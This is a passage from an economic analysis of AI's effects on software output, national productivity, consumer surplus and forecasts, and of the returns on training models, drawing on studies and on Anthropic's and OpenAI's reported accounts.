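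Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the opposite in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in coding activity was fairly stable for months and then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Practice alone is unlikely to explain such a sudden rise.

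Developers may also need time to discover what a new model can do. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) reports that messages per user rose by 44% between July 2025 and March 2026 at 500 companies that use Cursor. Developers first sent more requests of the usual difficulty and moved on to harder ones only after four to six weeks. This delay would blur the effect of any single release in monthly data. The figures come from Cursor's maker and measure how much people use AI, not what they produce with it.

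### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues measured output at several stages, including lines of code, commits (saved sets of related changes), and releases (packaged versions of a program that users can install).

| Measure | Increase from interactive agents | Increase from all AI tools combined |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 187% | about 290% |
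| Commits | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 20% | 30% |

The last column adds up separate estimates for autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents. Autonomous agents can't publish releases, so they add to every row except the last. This makes the middle column a fairer comparison, and there each 1% increase in code goes with about 0.09% more releases. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because people often adopt a tool when they are about to work harder. Developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run.

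Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by G while the effort stays fixed, this stage's output is multiplied by

[0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The model's constants were chosen to fit the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once for each of the five later stages predicts 9.1% more releases, close to the measured 10.2%. An unlimited supply of code would raise the prediction only to about 9.5%, so the marginal return on writing more code is almost zero in this model. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, which suggests that they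 also help with later stages.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, is more optimistic about Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, research output in a standard model rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. This estimate barely changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, researchers would have moved time from coding to other research, so AI must have made coding more than eight times as fast.

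But in Kwa's calculation, a line of code counts as equally useful before and after AI. AI may need 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, and may speed up routine code more than important code. If both are true, the gain falls to about twofold. Researchers may also write code that contributes little, because coding has become easy and fun. Kwa's central estimate is a 2.5-fold gain, which some colleagues at METR dispute.

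### Why more software has not meant more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the additional software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps and Chrome extensions also increased or stopped declining. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from 79% to 86%.

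A bottleneck in review could explain why so much code produces so few releases. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval. The company kept up partly by checking less carefully, which lowers the cost of each accepted change but risks missing more errors. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure excludes faults nobody had noticed yet.

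Review cannot explain why the apps that were released found so few users. Demirer and colleagues suggest that developers may have skipped the testing and polishing that make an app worth using. Alternatively, the apps may be as good as before, but people have limited time and attention for new ones. The data can't distinguish poor quality from weak demand. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which never appears in an app store and could account for much of the value.

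Some of the benefit may be delayed. The software company took ten months to approach its target, and releases in the GitHub data rose only gradually after developers adopted AI. The app data end in early 2026, about a year after coding agents came into wide use. If delay is the main reason, releases and use should keep rising even without better models.

The counts may also understate the gain. Interactive agents roughly quadrupled the lines in each commit, and each release may also contain more features than before. This could make the fall from 741% to 20% look steeper than it is. It would not explain why use of new apps stayed flat, because more useful features should attract more users.

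The return on a better model depends on which explanation is right. If review is the constraint, a model that finds errors reliably could be worth much more than one that writes code faster. If demand is the constraint, neither would add much value until developers found something more people wanted to use.

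## From productivity to national output and value for users

A worker who finishes a report in half the time adds to national output only if there is other useful work to do. Even then, the country gains little if reports make up a small part of its economy. Users can gain a lot from AI without adding much to gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year, because many of them pay nothing for it.

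### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

Economists often get from single tasks to the whole economy with a theorem named after Charles Hulten. In a competitive economy, a small fall in the cost of one activity raises total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by the activity's share of GDP times the proportional saving. If legal research makes up 1% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.1%. The gains from different activities add up:

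productivity gain = sum of (share of GDP × cost saving)

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, applied the theorem to ten years of AI. He estimated that AI can help with 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value, and that using it will pay on 23% of these within the decade. AI therefore changes 4.6% of all tasks. On those tasks it saves 27% of the labour cost, and labour makes up 57% of the total cost, so the total cost falls by 15.4%. The gain is

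0.046 × 0.154 ≈ 0.7%

over the whole decade, or 0.07% a year. (Versions of the paper give 0.71% or 0.66%.) Merali's forecast of 20% used the same formula but left out the 23%.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.7% may be too high. The experiments behind the 27% used tasks with clear measures of success, and he expects AI to save less on work such as diagnosing a patient, where the right answer depends on context and may not be known for months.

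### The same sum with newer inputs

Several of these inputs now look low. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (International Center for Law & Economics) cites an estimate that labour-cost savings could rise from 25% with current tools to 40% as the tools improve, and a finding that 36% of American workers used generative AI by December 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used some form of AI. For the range of tasks, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts all cognitive labour at about a third of GDP, whereas the labour in Acemoglu's exposed tasks comes to 11%.

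| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| AI saves 40% of labour cost, not 27% | 1.0% |
| AI pays on 36% of exposed tasks, not 23% | 1.1% |
| AI pays on 69% of exposed tasks, not 23% | 2.1% |
| Exposed labour is 33% of GDP, not 11% | 2.1% |
| 40% saving, 69% of tasks and 33% of GDP together | 9.2% |

The number of tasks on which people use AI affects the estimated gain more than the saving per task does. Either of the two larger changes to that number triples the gain, while the higher saving raises it by half. The 23% is probably the most outdated input, because it comes from research on computer vision and the cost of running a model has fallen steeply since that research. But the two adoption figures are poor replacements for it. The right figure is the share of exposed work on which AI saves money after the cost of checking its output,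 whereas the 69% includes any firm that uses AI, even if only to draft its newsletter.

Even the last row adds only about 0.9% a year. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply to Acemoglu in which the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure.

### Where the theorem stops holding

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, because an activity's share of GDP changes as it gets cheaper. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so a 1% rise in the productivity of software production raises the whole economy's output by about 0.02%. A hundredfold improvement would raise output by 9.6% if people kept spending 2% of their income on software. If they had little use for much more software, its share would shrink. With an elasticity of substitution of one half between software and everything else, the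 gain would be 2%. If software could easily replace other things, its share would grow and the theorem would underestimate the gain.

A second difficulty is that the formula gives no weight to products that do not exist yet, because they have no share of GDP. Statisticians have a similar problem after a product appears. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites a finding that the official US price index for telecommunications rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it was slow to include mobile phones.

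The largest omission from Acemoglu's estimate is faster research. The estimate covers cheaper production of what the economy already makes, whereas a better way of finding drugs or materials could raise productivity every year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he claims to cover the whole economic effect of AI but leaves out the most important channels. It argues that productivity growth might double if more fields could make advances by using a lot of computing power. If growth is 1% a year, doubling it for ten years adds about 10% to output, roughly fifteen times Acemoglu's total. The criticism of Acemoglu's scope is sound, but the doubling is a conjecture.

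### When half the tasks become free

Large changes call for a production function, a formula for how tasks combine into output. Suppose that an economy relies equally on two kinds of task, and let a and b be the amounts of each that it completes, both starting at 1. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, output is

Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Doubling a raises output by a third. Multiplying a by 10 raises output to 1.82, and multiplying it by 100 raises output to 1.98. If AI makes the first kind of task free, so that a has no limit, the term 0.5/a disappears and output is 2. Output only doubles even though half the tasks are free, because every product still needs some of b.

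Jones and Tonetti derive the general rule. If tasks with a share s of GDP become free, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The rule applies when σ is below 1, which makes the tasks complements. Their preferred value is 0.3.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
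| All cognitive labour (33%) | 1.19× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| Half of all tasks | 1.35× | 2× | 8× |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× |

The answer depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy in which AI does cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which is related to σ but distinct from it.

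The rule also holds the output of the other tasks fixed, so it assumes that people who lose their work to AI do nothing else. In the two-task example, if half the workforce moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, b would double and output would reach 4. For cognitive labour, with σ at 0.3, the gain would be about 48% instead of 19% if the displaced workers doubled the amount of physical work people do. An accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, so the lower figure may be more accurate at first.

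### Will the bottlenecks be automated too?

Economists call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even with the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Jones thinks AI may well raise that rate, but that the large gains will come only when machines can do the vast majority of the weak links.

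To estimate how long that might take, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation produces more ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. In their first scenario, machines improve at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they have in American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

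The historical rates are less certain than these results suggest. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines took over and when, a step they call "heroic". If automation has gone half as fast as the tool reported, their minimum estimate of the gap in American business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Critics mainly object to the timing. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040 as a result. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives reasons why automation might come earlier. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at whatever was holding them back, because that would be most profitable. Coey also suggests treating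 AI systems as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment, which would directly relieve the shortage of human labour.

The software company that He and colleagues studied is a small example of the first point, since it automated much of its code review once people could not keep up. But code review is easier to automate than nursing, and some limits are not tasks that AI could automate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics also change slowly. Coey also argues that AI will speed up its own improvement, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loop this requires is still too weak to sustain itself.

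The two sides agree on more than their forecasts suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once no task needs a person. If machines improve at the historical rate for the business sector, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether the last few percent of tasks can ever be automated. The important question for an investor today is therefore how fast machines take over the earlier tasks.

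### Delay or a small effect?

So far, firms report very small productivity gains from AI. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most of the executives' firms used AI, but 89% said it had not changed sales per employee over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, which is twice what Acemoglu predicts over ten years. American executives expected 2.3%.

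These averages are approximate because executives chose from five bands, and the researchers counted any gain above 5% as 7.5%, even if a firm had doubled its productivity. The same executives had been good at predicting their own sales a year ahead, but it is harder to predict what a new technology will do in three years.

Economists use the productivity J-curve, named after its shape on a chart, to explain why widespread use of AI might have little visible effect at first. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. When the firm adopts AI, five of them spend a year redesigning how it works, and the other 95 make 95 units. Measured productivity falls by 5%, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output, even though it is an investment. Later, all 100 employees use the new methods to make 110 units, and measured productivity jumps. During the dip, the figures look the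 same as they would if the technology were useless.

We can tell the two apart by looking at investment. If the J-curve explains the flat figures, firms should be spending heavily on training, new processes and equipment. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found that adoption at most firms was shallow, mainly through subscriptions. The typical firm had added little capital, unlike in earlier waves of technology. Baslandze and colleagues still think delay is the likely explanation, because revenue takes time to arrive. Their findings fit a short delay better than a deep J-curve, although the time staff spend redesigning their work would not be counted as capital.

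Following firms for several years after adoption would also help. If the gains from AI are delayed, early adopters should pull ahead of later ones even when both use the same models. Comparing users with non-users is less informative because larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt AI, as Yotzov and colleagues found.

National productivity statistics may have begun to show an effect from AI. Imas initially wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in experiments were not yet visible in aggregate data. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the American figures, he concluded that they showed signs of an AI effect and reported that the economist Jason Furman had reached the same conclusion. In May, Korinek and McKelvey still wrote that productivity statistics had barely risen. National figures can't settle whether AI has raised productivity,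 because productivity also rises and falls with the business cycle.

### What national accounts miss

AI is hard to measure in national accounts, partly because firms buy most of it as an input. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and sells $10 million of advice to households, GDP includes the $10 million and doesn't count the $1 million again. If AI makes the advice better at the same price, GDP rises only if statisticians notice the improvement. AI spending is also scattered across categories such as cloud computing, software and professional services, so the accounts don't show the size of the AI sector.

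Korinek and McKelvey estimated from data on electricity use, chips and rental prices that American spending on AI computing rose from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. They also estimated that the price of running a model of fixed quality fell 16-fold a year. Since spending on running models grew about 2.4-fold, the real quantity of AI output grew 39-fold. If all the improvement in AI had passed into final products, it would have added 2 percentage points to real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025.

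They present those last figures as an upper bound, and the bound is very generous because their price index tracks the cheapest model at each level of performance. If we use the 1.7-fold yearly fall that Zhu found in typical prices, the same spending implies that output grew about fourfold. Better benchmark scores may also do little for the firm's customers. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that statisticians are missing enough AI output today to change the headline figures much. They worry more about a future in which AI replaces labour, because people's time would then no longer limit the gains.

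### What users gain

GDP also leaves out consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) measured it in *What is Generative AI Worth?* with a choice experiment that asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, for one month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The shares who refused at each amount form a demand curve, and the area under it, up to $500, is the average value of a month's access.

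In March 2026 the average was $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying by the number of users gives the yearly surplus:

$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

The sellers' consumer revenue was about $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025, so they collected at most 8% of the combined revenue and consumer surplus. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a similar comparison for 2024, between a surplus of $97 billion and American revenue of about $7 billion. But the $14.2 billion excludes what businesses pay, and much of the surplus comes from work, since almost half of the users surveyed used AI for their jobs. Adding the surplus to an estimate of productivity gains would therefore count some benefits twice.

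A minority of users account for most of the surplus. The median user would have given up AI for a month for $11.48, and if everyone valued it that much, the total would be about $16 billion, close to the sellers' revenue. The average also depends on the survey's $500 limit, which 12% of respondents turned down. On the demand curve that the published mean and median imply, raising the limit to $1,000 would raise the average to about $200. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider their estimate conservative for this reason. But nobody in the survey had to give up their account, and people may name a higher price for a loss they only imagine. The sizes of these two opposing effects are unknown.

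The total also measures the value of having AI at all, whereas a developer deciding whether to train a better model needs to know how much value the improvement would add. Changes in the total over time are a rough guide. Of the $56 billion rise between July 2025 and March 2026, about $31 billion came from higher value per user, $20 billion from new users and the rest from the interaction of the two. *What is generative AI worth?*, by co-author Nguyen, reports that the surplus reached $183 billion in July 2026, but that value per user had slipped slightly since March. Models improved over those months, so either the typical user gained little from the improvement or the survey is too noisy to detect the gain.

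Some of this value is free time. UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business* describes a study of browsing histories from more than 200,000 American households. The study found that AI shortened online chores such as planning a holiday and left people with more leisure. GDP does not count time spent on these chores or on leisure.

### Why forecasts run from 0.1% to 30%

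AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts that AI will add from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to yearly growth over the next decade. After ten years, output would be 1% higher than without that added growth under the lowest forecast, and about 13 times as high under the highest.

| Forecast | AI's effect on yearly growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
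| Acemoglu | +0.07 points | AI pays on about 5% of tasks |
| OECD, slow adoption | +0.2 to 0.4 points | Firms take up AI slowly |
| OECD, fast adoption | up to +1.3 points | AI spreads like mobile phones and does more tasks |
| Goldman Sachs | +1.5 points | Firms invest in whatever proves profitable |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | about +8 points by 2040 | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
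| Bayesian Investor | at least +28 points by 2040 | Machines take over the bottlenecks early |

The figures are not strictly comparable, since some are averages over a decade and others are rates reached at the end of a simulation, and some measure productivity while others measure GDP. AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which growth reaches 18% a year, but it divides Korinek's yearly rate by Acemoglu's ten-year total. When both are expressed as yearly rates, the gap is more than 200-fold.

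Most of the real difference between forecasts comes from which effects they include. The OECD's estimates, which Conversable Economist summarises, combine the gain on each task, the share of tasks exposed and the pace of adoption, much as Acemoglu's do. Forecasts of this kind stay below about 2 percentage points of growth a year with any plausible inputs, because automating a task can save at most its whole cost. Forecasts reach 10 or 30 points only if automation keeps spreading to new tasks and, usually, AI also speeds up research. In Epoch AI's GATE model, for example, growth exceeds 30% because AI takes over nearly all work and the proceeds are reinvested in more computing power.

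AI Frontiers proposes a test for each disagreement. If AI is going to master only tasks with easily checked answers, copywriters' wages should fall while those of nurses and electricians hold up. If regulation and liability are what hold AI back, adoption should stall in medicine even as it continues in finance. And if AI can take over research itself, discoveries should begin to grow with computing power instead of with the number of researchers. That last test matters most for the highest forecasts, but its suggested measures, such as success rates in clinical trials and the time from starting research to filing a patent, take years to respond. Wages and adoption should change sooner.

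## The present value of training a model

The companies that train AI models collect only part of the gains that economists try to forecast. A developer pays for research and training before a model has any customers. The model then earns a gross profit, which is what customers pay minus the cost of serving them, only until customers switch to something better or cheaper. Training a model is therefore an investment in an asset that loses its value quickly.

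### A $5 billion model

Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop. It earns a gross profit of $4 billion in its first year on sale and $2 billion in its second, after which nobody wants it. At a discount rate of 15%, in billions of dollars,

NPV = −5 + 4/1.15 + 2/1.15² = −5 + 3.48 + 1.51 ≈ 0

The project just breaks even, so small changes in the assumptions decide whether it is worth doing.

| Change to the example | NPV |
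|---|---|
| None | about zero |
| The model earns for only one year | −$1.5 billion |
| Gross profit is 30% lower in both years | −$1.5 billion |
| Development costs 30% more | −$1.5 billion |
| The discount rate is 25% instead of 15% | −$0.5 billion |

The discount rate matters least because the money comes back so soon. A late launch can cost much more than a high discount rate. If the model comes out six months late and sales are only delayed, the developer loses about $0.3 billion. But if rivals release their models on schedule and the developer permanently misses half of the first year's profit, the loss is $1.7 billion.

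When a developer commits to computing capacity in advance, a fall in revenue can cause a larger percentage fall in gross profit. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and compares it to an airline that must pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. If serving customers normally costs half of revenue and the developer can't reduce that cost, a 15% fall in revenue cuts gross profit by 30%. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

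The $5 billion must also include the right costs. If the final training run took only a tenth of the research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, and compute were the only cost, the run would cost $500 million. Counting only that run would make the model seem to return ten times what the developer spent on it, but the developer could not have trained it without the other $4.5 billion of experiments. Some of those experiments will also help with later models, so charging all of them to this one understates its return.

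### When breaking even means overspending

An NPV of zero shows that the whole project is barely worth doing, but the developer also has to decide how large to make it. Let V be the present value of the gross profits from a model that costs S to develop. At the best budget, the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of value. The marginal return, which is the elasticity e of V to S times the average return V/S, is then one:

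e × V/S = 1, or V = S/e

If e is 0.5, NPV is highest when the profits are worth twice the cost. In the example they are worth only as much as the cost, so the last dollar brought back 50 cents. If the elasticity is the same at every budget, the developer should have spent $1.25 billion. The profits would then be worth $2.5 billion, for an NPV of $1.25 billion instead of zero. Whenever e is below one, a developer that only breaks even overall loses money on its last dollar.

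The elasticity probably varies with the budget. A model that costs a quarter as much to train might be clearly worse than its rivals and sell almost nothing. Near the point where a model overtakes its rivals, e could be well above one, since a little more spending would win a lot of customers. A developer just short of that point should spend more even if it is losing money, provided it can afford to reach and pass that point.

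### Demand that depends on quality

To work out how large the budget should be, Hao and Merrill combine a scaling law with a demand curve. In their theory, a company that wants to sell t tokens from a model of quality q can charge a price per token of

p = ω × f(q) − δ × t

where ω and δ are constants. Better quality raises the price, while selling more tokens lowers it. Quality means roughly the inverse of reducible loss, so halving that loss doubles quality.

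The function f describes how much customers value quality. Hao and Merrill assume that each customer will pay only for a model whose quality exceeds a personal threshold, and γ describes how these thresholds are distributed. At γ = −1, each extra unit of quality adds the same number of customers, so f(q) = q − 1. At γ = 0, each doubling of quality adds the same number, so f(q) = ln q and each extra unit adds fewer customers than the last. At higher values of γ, the gains from extra quality diminish even faster. Hao and Merrill consider γ = 0 a reasonable default but are very uncertain about it.

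A larger model is better if the developer also trains it on more text, but it costs more to train and to run. Let n be the number of parameters, d the number of training tokens and H the number of arithmetic operations that a dollar buys. Training takes 6nd operations and producing a token takes 2n. If the company sells the most profitable number of tokens,

profit = (ω × f(q) − 2n/H)² / 4δ − 6nd/H

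The first term is the gross profit and the second is the cost of training. At the best model size, a slightly larger model would add as much to gross profit as to training cost.

Quality rises slowly with spending. Hao and Merrill assume that a model's quality is proportional to n^0.3, where n is the model's size, and that the amount of training text grows in proportion to n. Training compute then grows with the square of n, so doubling quality takes about 100 times the compute.

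Their first case is a company limited by the cost of computing rather than a shortage of text. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms then justify larger models. Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on how fast the optimal training budget can grow, using Epoch AI's figures for yearly improvement in hardware (1.37-fold) and algorithms (threefold). At γ = 0, the limit is 4.11-fold a year. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, so they conclude that developers are increasing their spending too fast unless γ is about −0.77. At that value, doubling the quality of an already good model raises the highest price anyone will pay by about 70%, so returns to quality barely diminish.

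The limit of 4.11 applies to growth in dollars spent, but the fivefold growth is in arithmetic operations. Since a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, spending has grown about 3.65-fold a year, which is within the limit.

But the limit is also much too generous. Suppose γ is zero and the cost of running the model is small compared with the price. Gross profit is then K × (ln q)², where K is a constant. Raising the training budget S by 1% raises quality by 0.15% and gross profit by 0.003 × K × ln q. At the best budget this gain equals the extra cost, 0.01 × S, so

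S = 0.3 × K × ln q

The optimal budget is proportional to the logarithm of quality, so it hardly grows from year to year. Solving the same problem for other values of γ shows that growth of 3.65-fold a year is optimal only if γ is about −0.82. The two errors roughly cancel, so Hao and Merrill's conclusion still holds.

The solution also implies that, for a good model that is cheap to run, the elasticity e is 0.3 times −γ, or about 0.25 when γ is −0.82. At the best budget, gross profit should then be about four times the cost of training.

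In the second case, a company has run out of text. Hao and Merrill assume that a larger model would then be no better, so the best model size depends only on the amount of text. The best budget grows roughly with the square of that amount, so twice as much text justifies about four times the spending. Better hardware only makes the same model cheaper to train, so at current rates of improvement the best budget would fall by 27% a year. Developers are actually spending more. Their assumption is too pessimistic, because under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a larger model still performs somewhat better when the amount of text is fixed. Developers can also pay for synthetic text and reinforcement learning, which the theory leaves out.

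### What competition changes

Hao and Merrill assume that one company has the whole market, and they suggest adding competition in future work. Suppose a job done by the best model is worth $10 to a customer and costs $1 to run. A monopolist could charge almost $10 and keep almost $9. Now suppose several rivals offer a model whose work is worth $8 and also costs $1 to run. They undercut one another until the price is close to $1, which leaves the customer with a gain of about $7. The company with the best model can then charge only about $3 and keep about $2.

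If the company improves its model so that the job is worth $11, it keeps one dollar more in either case. That raises its profit by 11% if it is a monopolist and by 50% if it has competitors. Competition therefore makes the average return much lower and the elasticity higher. A theory based on monopoly will overstate how profitable models are, and it may understate how much companies have reason to spend. When the rivals improve their own model so that its work is worth $9, the leader's profit falls back to $2, and only the customers are better off, although the leader and its rivals have all spent more on training.

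The theory also assumes a fixed number of potential customers, but many people have started using AI for the first time, and products such as coding agents have created new uses for it. If the market grew 3.65-fold a year for such reasons, the best budget would grow just as fast even at γ = 0. Rapid growth in training budgets therefore isn't good evidence that customers value quality highly, because developers may instead expect many more customers.

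### Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed for a stock-market listing, and added third-quarter results in November. Revenue from January to September 2026 came to $33.2 billion, compared with $4.6 billion in 2025. The table takes revenue and operating results from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and from Strauss and O'Reilly. It takes compute costs from Dina (2026), *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, and from EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*.

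| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

At the start of 2025, Anthropic was spending $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026), so even the third quarter of 2026 was a great improvement. But the marginal return, estimated roughly from the change between quarters, got much worse. Each extra dollar of compute came with about $3 of extra revenue between the first and second quarters, and about $1.25 between the second and third.

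That decline partly reflects temporary costs. About half of the third quarter's compute came from short-term contracts, which cost Anthropic significantly more than its long-term ones. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and contract discounts also reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. Some of the compute was used to train models that were not yet on sale, so we shouldn't expect it to have raised revenue in the same quarter.

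The operating loss also included $2.0 billion for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares, which used no cash. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months, is an even worse measure of the return on models, because about $94 billion of it came from a rise in the value of shares Anthropic had promised to lenders.

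The accounts don't show whether Anthropic is spending the right amount on research, because they combine the compute costs of research and serving customers. If half of the third quarter's compute spending went to research, serving customers took about $5 billion of compute and left a gross profit of $12 billion before other direct costs, or 2.4 times the cost of research compute. If only a quarter went to research, the gross profit was $9.5 billion, or 3.8 times that cost. These ratios exclude the cost of research staff, but Anthropic's entire staff cost only $1.7 billion that quarter, about a sixth of what it spent on compute.

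Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left as gross profit, at about 44%. That now looks low, because Anthropic spent 48% of that quarter's revenue on all its compute, including research. For the margin to be 44%, other direct costs would have to be at least 8% of revenue. Strauss and O'Reilly want regulators to make AI companies report how many tokens they sell, what they earn and spend per token, and how much of their contracted capacity they use. Investors could then estimate gross profit directly.

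The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It therefore spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue, compared with $1.03 at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The periods differ, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic is the more efficient company.

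### Profit by model and profit by year

A laboratory can lose money every year even if every model it trains is profitable. Suppose that each model costs four times as much as the one before, and that a year later it earns a gross profit of twice its cost. In billions of dollars:

| Year | Gross profit from last year's model | Spending on the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
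| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| 4 | 32 | 64 | −32 |

The company doubles its money on every model, but its losses still grow each year. This happens whenever spending grows by a larger factor (here four) than each model returns (here two). People who judge profit by model conclude that the losses are a sign of growth. If the company trained no new model in year 5, it would make $128 billion.

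People who prefer to judge by year reply that the newest model is always the largest investment and has not earned anything yet. By year 4, the company has made a profit of $21 billion on its first three models and spent $64 billion on the fourth. If the fourth earns nothing, the company will have lost $43 billion overall. If the fourth earns $128 billion but the company stops training, that would be its last income, because customers would soon leave for rivals that had kept training. On this view, much of the spending on the next model is a cost of keeping current customers, so profit calculations should include it.

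Both calculations are correct. Profit by model shows whether past investments paid off, while profit by year shows how much outside money the company needs. Profit by model also depends on how the analyst divides the cost of shared research among models, so a company can make one model look more profitable by assigning more of that cost to the others.

A year's profit also depends on accounting choices. Anthropic used to buy most of its compute as a service and record the cost as the capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly note that it now leases more equipment directly and spreads the cost over time, as an oil company does with a new well. Reported profits could therefore change even if revenue from the models stayed the same.

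Cash figures are harder to reinterpret. Parekh reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and had $131.7 billion left in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used only about $9.4 billion of its investors' money, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. This suggests that its models up to then were good investments. The next ones are much larger bets. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $70 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments fall due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

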